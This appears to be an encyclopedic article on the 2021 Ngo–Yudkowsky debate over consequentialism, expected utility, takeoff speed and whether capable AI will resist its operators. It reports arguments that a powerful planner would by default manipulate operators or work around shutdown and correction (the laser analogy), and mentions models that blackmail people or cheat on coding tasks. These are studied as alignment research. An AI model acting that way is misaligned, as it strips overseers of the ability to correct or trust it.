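# The Ngo–Yudkowsky debate on AI capability gains (2021)

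## The debaters, the setting and the disagreement

*Ngo and Yudkowsky on AI capability gains* is the log of a written conversation between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. They talked on the chat service Discord on 14 September 2021 for a little over four hours, with breaks. They disagreed about how a very capable AI would reason and how quickly AI would go from weak to world-changing. Both questions matter for alignment, the problem of building an AI that does what its makers intend. No AI of the kind in dispute existed in 2021, so they spent much of the session discussing what could count as evidence about one.

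### The participants and the log

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. According to Transformer's *Book Review* of a later book of his, he started out trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. He began warning against it once he saw how hard such a system might be to control. According to MIRI's summary of his position, by September 2021 he thought the field had made almost no progress on alignment, and he had no promising research idea of his own.

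Ngo worked at OpenAI, which had released the language model GPT-3 the year before, and had earlier worked on AI safety at DeepMind. He granted from the start that people would find it very hard to align arbitrarily capable AIs. He was less sure that people would have to align such AIs themselves, since at some point AIs would be doing most of the work.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, moderated. He shared much of Yudkowsky's outlook, and in 2025 the two published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a warning about superintelligent AI. In the debate he mostly restated each man's view for the other, and some of the clearest statements of both positions are his.

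MIRI posted the log in November 2021 on its own blog, LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum. It is the second in a series, the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations, which researchers including Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra later joined. The editors lightly edited the text, fixing typos and a few confusing sentences, moving some messages so that the exchange reads in order, and removing the names of people who did not want to appear. They also inserted comments that the participants wrote weeks afterwards, some of which change the meaning of the original messages. For example, Yudkowsky wrote on 14 September that he expected AGI to kill everyone before anyone commercialised self-driving cars. Two months later he called this "incautiously put" and suggested that he merely would not be surprised by it.

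Yudkowsky also asked readers of the series not to describe any one idea as his *main* idea, because he talks at length about whatever point the other person is stuck on and would have emphasized different points with a different opponent. The logs discuss consequentialism at length because Ngo and others doubted the conclusions he drew from it, though Yudkowsky himself regarded it as close to an obvious background fact.

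### Four terms

Yudkowsky uses "consequentialism" to mean reasoning that searches possible courses of events and chooses actions based on their outcomes. The term describes how a mind or anything else actually selects actions, unlike the ethical theory of the same name, which concerns what people ought to do. More abstractly, he described a consequentialist process as one that finds an input *x*, such as a plan, for which *S*(*R*(*x*)) is high, where *R* gives the result of carrying out *x* and *S* scores that result.

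An essay he wrote in 2007 gives an example from an experiment with chimpanzees. Food lies in a locked transparent box, the key to that box lies in another locked transparent box, and so on through five boxes. A second chain of five boxes leads to no food. The experimenter offers two keys, one for the start of each chain. To choose correctly, the chimpanzee has to work backwards from the food, which chimpanzees can learn to do.

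Yudkowsky applies the word to much more than such deliberate planning. He calls a cat that catches mice in many different surroundings "a baby consequentialist", even if no single part of its brain is visibly running a search, because evolution and past hunts have tuned the parts to catch mice together. He would also apply the word to a malfunctioning time machine that emitted whatever outputs led to more paperclips. This broad usage matters for the argument because he thinks the danger comes from strong selection of outputs for their results, regardless of what does the selecting.

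Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. "Fast" and "slow" describe how much time and visible change come before and during takeoff. Yudkowsky expected a fast takeoff. He guessed that less than five years would separate AGI of about human level from AGI that would destroy the world if someone ran it on more hardware.

A pivotal act is an action, taken with an AI's help, large enough to stop anyone else from destroying the world with AI. Yudkowsky thought that, in the best case, only a very few groups would have AGI for the first three months to two years, and all of them would refrain from scaling it up to a lethal level. After that, too many others would have it, so somebody would need to use the interval to change the situation permanently. He knew of no way to do this without AI's help; if there were one, people could do it already. His usual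 example of a pivotal act was building self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the type of chip on which most AI runs. He used it to convey how powerful the act would have to be, not as a proposal, and he did not disclose the act he actually had in mind.

### The conversation of 5–12 September

The debate of 14 September continued an earlier one, which MIRI published as *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty*. The earlier debate consists of two long sessions, on 5 and 8 September, and written summaries up to the 12th. In it, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether an AI could be strong enough to perform a pivotal act without being a dangerous consequentialist.

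Yudkowsky thought that the first AIs strong enough to carry out a pivotal act would by default be dangerous consequentialists. He argued that because reality is complicated, even a simple goal takes complicated actions to achieve, and those actions have to be found by searching for what leads to the goal. An AI that searches well enough to design nanomachines would then have most of what it needs to find ways around its operators. He compared hoping for the first ability without the second to trying to build a system that drives red cars very well but cannot drive blue ones. He corrected Ngo's summaries whenever they implied that he thought this was impossible. He believed that with enough understanding people could build almost any kind of mind, but he expected training to produce both abilities by default, and expected the world to end before anyone learned how to avoid that.

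Ngo proposed several ways to avoid the problem, beginning with less general systems. He suggested that an AI trained only on theorems might far surpass human mathematicians without acquiring any goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky conceded more on this point than on any other. He said that if a machine-checkable proof of some theorem would save the world, he would drop everything to pursue it, but he knew of no such theorem. He considered science less promising than mathematics because scientists form hypotheses about the real world and devise experiments, and devising an experiment already involves searching for a set-up with particular consequences.

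A system could also be less agentic, which for Ngo meant roughly lacking large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long periods. GPT-3 could do a range of reasoning tasks while showing little sign of such motivations or ability. Ngo imagined an AI that had trained only on experiments lasting hours or days. If it ran for a month, it might forget what it was doing, because nothing in its training had rewarded long-term memory. Yudkowsky replied that the language model Transformer-XL had, as he recalled, trained on sequences of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then coped with about 4,000. Ngo did not find this tenfold increase surprising, and Yudkowsky said that even a hundredfold increase would not surprise him. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 was passive because it had memorised a vast number of shallow patterns, and he suspected that memorising more of them would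 not lead to AGI.

Ngo and Yudkowsky also discussed a planner that states plans but does not execute them. Someone describes a situation, which may be hypothetical, and a goal, and the system writes down what would lead from one to the other. Ngo conceded that such a system must reason about consequences, but he denied that this makes it a consequentialist, because it does not choose what to write as a means to some end of its own. Yudkowsky accepted the distinction and thought such a system might be somewhat safer, if anyone could train one. But he objected that it is very close to a dangerous system, because if someone gives it the actual world as its hypothetical, it will plan for the actual world with no internal change. Its plans might also harm the people who read them.

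Ngo still hoped for systems that reason under constraints. He suggested that plenty of training data rewarding obedience might instil a restraint about as strong as the human survival instinct, or that training might tilt an AI towards spending 99 per cent of its thinking on the task and 1 per cent on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that optimising hard for a thing tends to yield something correlated with it, and that the 1 per cent would be lethal in an AI that designs nanomachines. He also doubted that the AI's thinking would divide that way, since working on the task and manipulating the operators would both be outputs that lead to the goal. Ngo kept to the general approach, and on 25 September *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* set out his case for fairly narrow AI that reaches superhuman level in many kinds of science, with training that rewards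 it for doing well on bounded tasks.

Much of the disagreement depended on how far beyond human ability an AI can go before dangerous general search comes with it, which nobody had measured. Ngo had in mind systems slightly above human level, which might still be as uneven in their abilities as people are. Yudkowsky thought that a pivotal act required something noticeably better than any human engineer. When they discussed whether a nanomachine designer could be narrow and safe, he answered, "Perhaps, but not by default", and doubted that he could explain how he knew.

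### The laser analogy

Soares tried to supply the missing explanation in his notes of 12 September. He reasoned that saving the world seems to take a long series of clever actions that force history into a narrow band of outcomes; if a few stupid ones were enough, people could start at once. A plan that hits such a narrow target in a wide range of circumstances must include ways to recover when something goes wrong. Its parts must also not work against each other, as they would if the plan traded five oranges for two apples and then the two apples for four oranges.

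Yudkowsky calls the opposite property coherence, and had compared it to photons in a laser all pointing the same way. Soares extended the comparison to a laser that must reach a small, distant target, and so has to refocus when it meets fog and redirect itself when it meets a mirror. Operators who decide to shut the AI down are like the fog, and operators who decide to give it a different aim are like the mirror. Whatever keeps the plan on target despite other disturbances will by default also work against the operators, who want the plan to correct for nearly every disturbance but not for the ones they cause. Coherence also doesn't determine what the plan aims at, so an excellent plan can have a terrible goal.

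Yudkowsky replied, "GOOD ANALOGY". He thought it conveyed why corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off, conflicts with powerful planning. The analogy does explain that conflict, but it gives no reason to think that useful plans have to be laser-like. Soares guessed that Ngo would disagree on this point, since he could accept the whole argument and conclude that people had better save the world without laser-like plans. Soares admitted that GPT-3 had surprised him by how far shallow patterns could go, but he still expected them to fall short of either saving the world or destroying it.

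This earlier conversation is also the one that reached a wider public. In *Practically-a-book review*, Scott Alexander (2022) presented it on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, as a clash between a field that had become respectable and well funded and one of its founders, who thought the field's clever solutions would fail. The review focuses on the difference between AI as a tool and AI as an agent, and mainly covers the exchanges of 5–12 September.

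### What they disagreed about on 14 September

Near the end of the second session, Ngo had said that Yudkowsky deferred too much to one very abstract idea and had made the same mistake before. The new session started from that criticism. Its log has four parts. One covers unforeseen "miracles" and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and so becomes better at improving it further. Another covers expected utility, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The other two cover how to judge expected utility theory, and governments and the economy.

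Ngo agreed that a strongly consequentialist AI would be very dangerous, but he doubted that the abstraction was very informative about the AIs that will matter first. He noted that Yudkowsky had once argued at length about recursive self-improvement, and that AI had then become far more capable without it. Consequentialism, he thought, might likewise be sound in theory but irrelevant in practice. He also argued that if expected utility theory were as deep as Yudkowsky believed, it should have produced some successful prediction that people had not already made on other grounds. Finally, Ngo thought there could be an intermediate period in which AI is powerful enough to change the world but not yet able to take it over. Researchers could use that period to learn to align real systems, and governments would have time and reason to react.

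Yudkowsky replied that he had been right about self-improvement but had overlooked something duller, that sheer computing power would bring large gains first. He said his claim had always concerned what happens once an AI is capable enough, and that nothing had refuted it. He used "expected utility" to mean the very simple idea that people want some things more than others, think some things more likely than others, and act on both. He saw this confirmed daily and expected an AI that solves many novel problems to work the same way. He was confident enough to act on this view while watching for surprises, but did not claim it was as certain as a law of physics. He expected no long intermediate period and little useful preparation from governments.

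Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, posted a short summary under the log that divides the two men along the same lines. He called it "comically oversimplified", and neither debater endorsed it. Bensinger wrote that Ngo thinks harmless AI might transform and enrich the world for a decade before AGI, but in the conversation Ngo only raised such a decade in a question, and Soares ascribed the expectation to him. At the end, Ngo said that he had not yet changed his mind much. He was surprised that the dispute had come to depend on the speed of takeoff, and he asked Yudkowsky for a longer reply to Christiano's 2018 essay on that subject.

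## The argument from theory: does expected utility tell us how a powerful AI will reason?

Ngo's comparison with recursive self-improvement (RSI) refers to Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that AI would scale up quickly. Yudkowsky relied heavily on RSI in reply. Over the following decade, AI's gains came instead from deep learning, the training of large neural networks, and Ngo suspected that consequentialism would prove an equally incomplete guide.

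### Self-improvement and the "Law of Earlier Failure"

Yudkowsky agreed that he had missed something in 2008, but he and Ngo disagreed about what it was. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had overlooked how powerful abstractions become messier when applied to the real world. Yudkowsky considered this a truism, useless unless it helps predict which way things will go. Ngo answered that it does, because the messiness makes events differ from what the abstraction predicts.

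Yudkowsky preferred to explain his mistake by something close to what he calls the Law of Earlier Failure, which holds that projects tend to fail at some dull early stage, before they reach the interesting problems. A company that cannot hire enough programmers to build its app never finds out whether the app could handle a million users. Similarly, Yudkowsky had prepared his most powerful argument against Hanson and had not noticed that Hanson's case could fail sooner, for the mundane reason that using 10,000 specialised chips on a problem gets results. He said that his argument was correct but addressed the wrong subject, and that the lesson was therefore different from the one he would draw if he had chosen the right subject and argued wrongly about it.

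The distinction seemed mainly semantic to Ngo. He argued that anyone who uses such an argument to forecast the future also assumes that nothing else will break the abstraction or make it much less relevant, and that if this assumption is false, the argument is incorrect. Yudkowsky replied "Sure" and added that people should learn to say such assumptions out loud. Ngo then argued that Yudkowsky needs an assumption of this kind to get from consequentialism to human extinction, and that a surprising revolution in AI would make it harder to believe, even if nobody knows in advance what the revolution will be. He added that anyone who had learned in 2008 that a surprising revolution was coming should have become less confident that RSI was the key to understanding AGI.

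Yudkowsky objected that he had only ever described RSI as the way AI would go far beyond human level, not as the way it would reach human level. He recalled this somewhat differently in another exchange, where he counted RSI among the "old tricks that I thought would be necessary" for scaling a system past human level. He added that doing without RSI made it more plausible that AI could stay for a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence, which is close to the intermediate period Ngo hoped for.

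Ngo's last step seems right, though it supports less than he wanted. Deep learning surprised Hanson's side too, since capabilities did scale quickly. Expecting another surprise should make us less sure of any particular story, including the reassuring ones. Yudkowsky thought it entirely reasonable to suspect another revolution before AGI, but he compared expecting one with particular benefits to hoping to win the lottery because the first ball came up 37.

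Yudkowsky called such a benefit a "miracle", which Ngo had mistakenly taken to mean something too improbable to plan for. Yudkowsky wanted people to prepare to exploit a good surprise without knowing where it would come from. Ngo asked how likely it was that a miracle would save humanity, and Yudkowsky declined to give a number. When Ngo asked whether it was more or less than 10%, Yudkowsky said "Less", and explained that much of his pessimism came from how unprepared people were to take advantage of a miracle. Ngo said he was now much less confident about how far they disagreed on how AIs would think. Yudkowsky still saw a difference, because his model ruled out something that Ngo's allowed.

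### Expected utility and the money pump

What Yudkowsky's model rules out depends on expected utility. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*, the formula is

EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*),

where *P* is the probability of each outcome if the agent takes the action and *U* is how much the agent values it. Suppose an agent can have something it values at 4 for certain, or take an even chance of something it values at 10 and otherwise get nothing. The gamble has an expected utility of 5, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes it. Yudkowsky did not mean that a mind must do this sum in words or numbers. He saw expected utility wherever something attaches relative weights to possible paths through time and acts accordingly.

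One traditional reason to expect a capable mind to work this way comes from theorems. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet four conditions behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Completeness means that, given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or values them equally. Transitivity means that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. The other two conditions concern gambles.

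A money pump shows what can happen to an agent that breaks one of these conditions. An agent might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and be willing to pay £1 to swap anything for something it likes better. If it starts with A, it will pay £1 to swap A for C, another £1 to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It then has A again and is £3 poorer. Yudkowsky told Ngo that learning his concept of utility might require working through a few dozen cases like this, and finding in each the trades that exploit an agent whose choices supposedly cannot fit expected utility.

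Ngo asked about an agent that turns down money for the sake of honour. Yudkowsky replied that an observer might see honour as a way of steering towards some destination, whether or not the agent sees it that way. This answer makes the example consistent with expected utility theory, but it also shows how hard it is to name a choice that would count against the theory.

The money pump shows that an agent with circular preferences loses money if it acts on each preference separately and keeps meeting someone who offers the next trade. It does not show that an AI with circular preferences would keep trading, since the AI might notice after one lap and stop. It also does not show what an AI would want, or that training produces anything that could be called preferences. Applying the argument to a trained AI requires a further claim about training. In an online discussion, one defender of the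 argument claimed that reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, will discourage strategies that run in circles if the reward depends on later outcomes. That is a good reason to expect consistency in whatever the training measures, but how much of it carries over to everything else is an empirical question.

### Shah's objection: any behaviour maximises something

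Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that the theorems do not imply goal-directed behaviour. Any agent, however pointless its behaviour, has some action it would take after each possible history of the world. The agent perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to that action and 0 to any other. A robot that only twitches therefore counts as an expected-utility maximiser, and no trader can exploit it because it never trades. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) likewise notes that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour when it applies to whole histories.

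Shah later supported this point by considering a world without chance. An AI that could foresee everything there would presumably be no less dangerous, but the theorem would amount to little more than the claim that preferences are transitive. He thought it would be strange if transitivity alone could show that AI will kill people. He did not conclude that AI is safe. He thought people were likely to build goal-directed systems, but his reasons concerned people and training, which the theorems do not cover.

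Critics mostly accepted the argument's logic but disputed its importance. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, an early response, called the argument technically sound but said it missed a connection between coherence and goals. Katja Grace (2021) gave a fuller account of that connection in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She pointed out that an argument can show that a behaviour is less likely without showing that it is impossible. She also distinguished an agent that looks coherent from one that is coherent given its internal preferences.

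Her example is an assistant program that buys a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 and cannot attend the classes. An observer could invent a utility function that this sequence maximises. But if the program is actually driven by a liking for memberships, for better memberships and for saving money, and the strengths of these likings shift from one comparison to the next, then it is wasting money by its own standards, and it or its makers have a reason to fix it. Grace expected such repairs to leave an agent wanting roughly what it wanted before but pursuing it with less waste, so that it would look more goal-directed and would rarely end up as a twitching robot.

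This is probably the best answer to Shah, though Grace was cautious about it and did not know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, and they still make choices that violate expected utility theory, as in the Allais paradox. If a system has nothing like preferences, the pressure may have nothing to act on. So the theory describes how an agent will tend to behave once outcomes matter to it, but something else, such as its training, has to explain why they matter.

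### Thornley's objection: gaps in preferences

Writers on AI risk often claim that coherence theorems prove an agent must either act like an expected-utility maximiser or be liable to choose a strategy when a plainly better one is available. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, for example, assume completeness, and their proof does not show that an agent loses anything by violating it.

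Suppose an agent cannot rank A against B. This differs from valuing them equally, because a small change to one of them need not make the agent prefer either. The agent may prefer A to A−, which is A minus £1, and still be unable to rank A− against B. A trader can try to exploit this by offering B for A and then A− for B. The agent has no objection to either swap, and after both it is £1 poorer. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Gustafsson makes the most extensive case for expected utility, starting from a money pump against incomplete preferences and deriving the other conditions from there.

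The agent can easily defend itself by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up A, it refuses A−, and the pump stops. Petersen formalised a choice rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps in general. This matters for safety because an AI that does not rank being switched off against staying on might have no reason to resist being switched off.

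One commenter under *There are no coherence theorems* replied that the title is plainly wrong, since the theorems exist, and that Thornley would have to argue harder against completeness and against other ways of reaching the same conclusion. A better reply follows from the defence. An agent that has swapped A for B and now refuses A− is acting as if it preferred B to A−, so following the rule has filled part of the gap in its preferences. Over a long series of choices, it may increasingly resemble an agent with complete preferences. But the theorems do not show how far this goes, which depends on the choices the agent faces.

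### The demand for advance predictions

Yudkowsky relied less on theorems than on how much expected utility explains. Ngo therefore asked what people had predicted with it. He argued that if the idea were as deep as Yudkowsky believed, someone should have used it to make a new prediction that came true, and he suggested successes in economics as examples. Yudkowsky thought that far too narrow and pointed to the Moon landings instead, but Ngo wanted predictions made in advance, not facts that expected utility could explain afterwards.

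Yudkowsky answered that deep theories seldom get credit for such predictions, because people have usually predicted the same things already on shallower grounds. He compared expected utility to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that humans will enjoy activities associated with reproduction. He imagined a sceptic calling this common sense, and argued that the sceptic fails to see how else things could have been, since without evolution organisms would have no more reason to want sex than to want to roll down hills. As an everyday example, he said expected utility successfully predicts that someone who wants money will look for a way around a regulation that blocks one way of making it.

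Ngo accepted the comparison with evolution but replied that biologists have used the theory to make many novel predictions as well as to explain familiar facts. Yudkowsky said that his theory yields the same kind of claims about things people can already check as about things they cannot. Ngo objected that any theory can do that. Yudkowsky answered that this is true only if someone derives the predictions invalidly, and Ngo said that whether Yudkowsky had derived his own validly was the point at issue. Ngo thought that people often overestimate how well an elegant theory fits the data they already have, and that falsifiable predictions are close to the only reliable safeguard against this. Yudkowsky replied that he had addressed this in his earlier essays, the Sequences, because people use the lack of a good enough advance prediction as an excuse to reject evolutionary psychology and some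 predictable dangers of AGI.

Yudkowsky then asked whether numbers, addition and probability were deep theories, and what probability had ever predicted. Ngo cited most applications of the central limit theorem, which says that the sum of many independent random quantities tends towards a bell curve, almost regardless of how each one varies. Yudkowsky replied that by that standard he could credit expected utility theory with every algorithm that uses it, such as those for deciding when to stop searching and take the best offer. He called this "cheap and indeed invalid", and irrelevant to what goes on inside an AGI. Ngo thought these examples were better than nothing but connected only to shallow properties of the theory.

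Late in the session, Ngo asked Yudkowsky for his biggest disagreement with Christiano's essay on takeoff. Yudkowsky responded with a fair complaint of his own, wondering whether it had occurred to Ngo to ask what detailed predictions the essay's theories had made. By Yudkowsky's account, much of the essay explains why nobody should expect those theories to fit even the known pace of human evolution. Anyone who forecasts AGI has to work without a well-tested theory. Yudkowsky compared his position to being lost in a forest, where he would guess which way was north and walk, with less confidence than if he had a map. Ngo replied that if people are less lost than Yudkowsky thinks, the weaknesses of the theory that implies they are lost matter a good deal.

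### A theory or a metaphor

The argument continued in the comments under the published log. Yudkowsky wrote that Ngo was treating probability theory as the same kind of theory as Newton's theory of gravity, which makes a claim about the physical world and led astronomers to Neptune. Yudkowsky saw probability theory as reasoning that is valid wherever its assumptions hold. He compared it to calculus, which Newton would not be asked to justify by using it to produce a valuable object. He said the right question is how we know that a particular thing in the world comes close to the abstraction.

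Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether the abstraction made sense. He thought expected utility had a clear meaning in narrow artificial settings such as defined gambles, but might be only an evocative metaphor when applied to minds in general, like applying fluid dynamics to the economy because money "flows". He compared consequentialism to George Soros's theory of reflexivity and theories of self-organisation, which their supporters can also fit to almost anything. Yudkowsky might have a crisp concept that he could not easily convey, so Ngo asked for impressive predictions as a second-best way to check it. This position is stronger than the one he took in the debate, because it does not require every valid idea to have produced a prediction as striking as the existence of Neptune.

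John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, offered the most concrete answer, an advance prediction about metabolism on which he had seen no data. Bacteria can often turn substance A into B and also B back into A. Running both reactions at once would waste energy, so a bacterium should suppress one of them, depending on which substance it has more of. Utility theory extends this to a whole network of reactions. It should be possible to assign each substance a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients have a higher total value than its products. Expected utility applies to stores such as fat, whose value should be a weighted average of their values in the different environments the organism might meet.

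Wentworth added that if the prediction failed, the most likely explanation was that the cell was using the resources for something useful that nobody had yet understood. Adam Shimi, who studies how alignment researchers reason, worried that this left no way to show the theory wrong. Wentworth answered that if biologists examined the anomaly and found nothing new, that would be "a very big strike" against expected utility. This makes the theory testable, provided people agree beforehand when to stop looking for a hidden use.

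Ngo welcomed the example. But even if it succeeded completely, it would be about cells that natural selection has tuned for a very long time, and it would not show how closely a trained AI fits the same pattern. Wentworth also distinguished consequentialism from coherence, which Yudkowsky tends to conflate. A system with plenty of resources can reach its goal while wasting a lot of them, so it can be consequentialist without being very coherent.

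Another commenter suggested that reinforcement learning was itself a success for expected utility theory, since it more or less puts the theory into practice. Ngo found this helpful but wanted to think about it more. Engineers choose to train these systems for expected reward, so the method's success shows that the mathematics is useful for building agents. It doesn't show whether the trained network itself weighs outcomes by expected utility.

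### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Four years later, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a harsher version of Ngo's demand in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They were reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the AI company Mechanize, whose critics say that its work will destroy the world. They wrote that a theory of deep learning is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts nothing testable about systems that come before superintelligence, though they did not ask for evidence from a superintelligence itself, which nobody could supply. They accused Yudkowsky and Soares of failing to foresee how friendly language models would be, and then claiming that their theory had been compatible with friendly models all along.

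Barnett and colleagues were attacking the claim that training gives AIs alien motives. This differs somewhat from Ngo's target, and they had little to say about expected utility. The book's online appendix offers evidence for the claim, including models that blackmail people or cheat on coding tasks, and says such cases look just like what a theory of alien drives predicts. Barnett and colleagues replied that blackmail and cheating are very human behaviour. Their reply has some merit, but it also shows that the two sides had not agreed in advance what an alien motive would look like. Without that agreement, the same behaviour can seem to confirm either view.

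MIRI does not appear to have published a reply, though others defended its side. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of Barnett and colleagues said that Yudkowsky had long ago anticipated people who accept only one kind of evidence. Barnett has made the same complaint against MIRI in an online comment, and a commenter replied that if two theories predict the same things until some date, neither is more falsifiable than the other until then. That is correct, and it applies equally to the theory that superintelligent AI will be safe. But it does not justify confidence in either theory, and Yudkowsky was more confident than Ngo in 2021.

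## The argument from evolution and human beings

Yudkowsky said that natural selection and human beings are the only two major data points on general optimisation, which here means finding ways to reach outcomes across many kinds of problem. Natural selection produced wings, eyes and immune systems without foresight, while people have produced vaccines and spacecraft by thinking ahead. No AI in 2021 could handle a comparable range of problems.

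Yudkowsky thought people could either reason carefully about what a theory implies for evolution and human beings, even though the outcomes are already known, or profess humility and rely on an unstated theory anyway. Ngo thought the shortage of data made it worse that nobody had used expected utility to discover anything new about either case. Because evolution produced human beings, the two cases are also only a single example of what sort of generally intelligent mind a long process of selection will produce.

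### From the savanna to the Moon

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence was the Apollo programme. He remarked that training "protein blobs" for life on the savanna had also got them to the Moon. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who survived and had children on the African plains, where a talent for rocketry was no advantage. Yet their descendants landed on the Moon with brains much like theirs, so some ability selected for the old tasks must also work on very different ones.

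Yudkowsky explained this by saying that the human brain is large but "the coherence in it is simple". He meant that the brain weighs outcomes by expected utility, and that this pattern is much smaller than the brain that carries it out. He argued that a very simple pattern can carry over to situations only weakly similar to the ones that produced it. A long list of separate habits for finding water and avoiding lions would have been no use in space. If training on many hard problems gives an AI the same simple pattern, its abilities should also spread to problems its makers never set, including some they would not want it to solve.

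Human abilities have spread this far, so it is clearly possible, but Yudkowsky's explanation of why they did is less secure. People on the savanna also had language, imitation and skilled hands, so the Moon landings do not show that the weighing of outcomes, in particular, was what carried over. Apollo also employed 400,000 people at its peak, a figure Ngo later quoted when comparing large government projects, and they relied on centuries of written mathematics and engineering. People with similar brains had lived for tens of thousands of years without coming close to reaching the Moon. Any explanation of the landings therefore has to include culture, which became the centre of Ngo's own account.

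### Honour and the instinct not to kill

On 14 September, though, Ngo began by looking for human behaviour that did not fit the pattern. His first example was honour. Yudkowsky said that selection for other outcomes would not have produced honour unless it helped to reach some destination. Ngo replied that people often do not see such concepts as means to anything. Someone with an instinct not to kill may refuse to kill without a further goal in mind, even though evolution produced that instinct. Yudkowsky called this "a defect of human reflectivity". He thought people's behaviour still steers towards outcomes without their noticing.

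Ngo then argued that evolution had shaped this steering for a different environment, so it could keep working in a new one only if people reflected on what they were doing or if the two environments were very similar. Yudkowsky called this "false" because he thought reflection could not help unless the underlying pattern already carried over. He pointed out that people can count sheep correctly without thinking about why 2 + 2 = 4, and said he did not have time to work out why more than 0.01 per cent of his own thoughts do anything.

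Part of this was a misunderstanding. Yudkowsky had said that "you" can see honour as a way of reaching a destination, and Ngo took "you" to mean the honourable agent, when Yudkowsky meant an outside observer. Ngo also asked whether the instinct not to kill was one of the simple patterns, and Yudkowsky said no. He doubted that all cultures share the instinct, recalling that fights within the tribe caused 40 per cent of deaths among men of the Yanomami, an Amazonian people. In his view, the ability to reach outcomes carries over to new surroundings because it is simple, while a particular scruple lacks that advantage. His later argument about alignment depends on the same contrast.

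Lukas Gloor, commenting under the log, shared most of Yudkowsky's intuitions but wondered whether he had spent much time imagining people with benign motives who care less about how the world turns out than about whom they want to help or respect, or whose example they want to follow. Gloor noted that the characters in Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* are either philosophically unsophisticated or "scary consequentialists plotting all the time". If some real people readily accept correction and have no strong agenda of their own, this disposition could perhaps come naturally to an AI too.

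Ngo agreed. He added that one of the weakest parts of Yudkowsky's case was the comparison between the mathematician John von Neumann and a village idiot. Yudkowsky had used it to argue that the next step above humans would be much more consequentialist than most humans. Ngo regretted not pressing him on it.

In a conversation that November, which MIRI published as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, Shah similarly asked Yudkowsky why human scientists do not try to take over the world to do the best possible science. Yudkowsky replied that most people are not clever enough to have that option, and that groups with more engineering did take over large parts of the world. Empires did do this, but not to make better predictions. Shah's point was that people can pursue a scientific goal without making it their final goal, so the danger depends on what the final goal is.

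### Humans and chimpanzees

Ngo gave his fuller answer on 25 September in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. He expected Yudkowsky to claim that a system which memorises patterns must change sharply in how it thinks before it can reason reliably about unfamiliar subjects. He also expected Yudkowsky to cite humans as the main evidence. Ngo doubted that humans had gone through such a change, because their brains are very similar to those of chimpanzees and evolution had little time to redesign them after the two lines separated.

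He preferred to explain human success by more modest differences. Humans have bigger brains, by a factor of three to four as he recalled. They have many small adaptations of motivation and attention, such as infants' focus on language and mimicry, that make them much better at learning from each other. They also grow up in a rich culture, which includes deliberate teaching, as the researcher Beth Barnes pointed out in a comment.

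The small adaptations mattered most to Ngo. He thought that chimpanzees have reasonably general intelligence, but that nothing directs it towards the skills a modern economy rewards. Selection for those skills is much stronger where culture accumulates, and chimpanzees evolved without such a culture. Accumulation depends heavily on how accurately each generation copies the last, so a modest improvement in copying could have enormous effects without any new way of thinking. AI systems, by contrast, learn from human language and culture from the beginning, so later systems cannot get a sudden gain from access to culture that their predecessors lacked.

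Ngo then made predictions about two imaginary cases. He thought that if chimpanzees had the human adaptations for learning and cooperation and grew up in an equally rich culture, they could do a range of manual jobs and plausibly operate machinery. He cited Washoe, a chimpanzee who grew up in a human family, as moderately impressive but very uncertain evidence. He also claimed that a species with only a chimpanzee's general intelligence would be superhuman at science if it were as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to physical survival. Nobody can test these predictions, and Ngo conceded that the second case was "a pretty weird thought experiment".

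He inferred that an AI trained only to answer questions, and able to do so at human level, would have nearly as much trouble acting in the world as chimpanzees have doing science. Barnes disagreed, because predicting the world and influencing it seemed to her much more alike than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science. Her argument seems stronger, since a good answer to a question about how to achieve something already contains most of a plan.

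Carl Shulman, who studies the future of AI, pointed to other sources of sudden gains. Slightly better accuracy at each step can make long chains of reasoning far more reliable. Suppose a project needs 1,000 steps and any mistake ruins it. A worker who errs on 1 per cent of steps will finish about once in 23,000 attempts, but one who errs on 0.1 per cent will finish more than a third of the time. Shulman expected such effects in programming, engineering, management, strategy and persuasion, and thought AIs might also develop forms of "super-culture" that do not work with humans. His comment does not dispute Ngo's explanation of the past, but it weakens the forecast based on it, because AI could still make a sudden gain from something other than culture.

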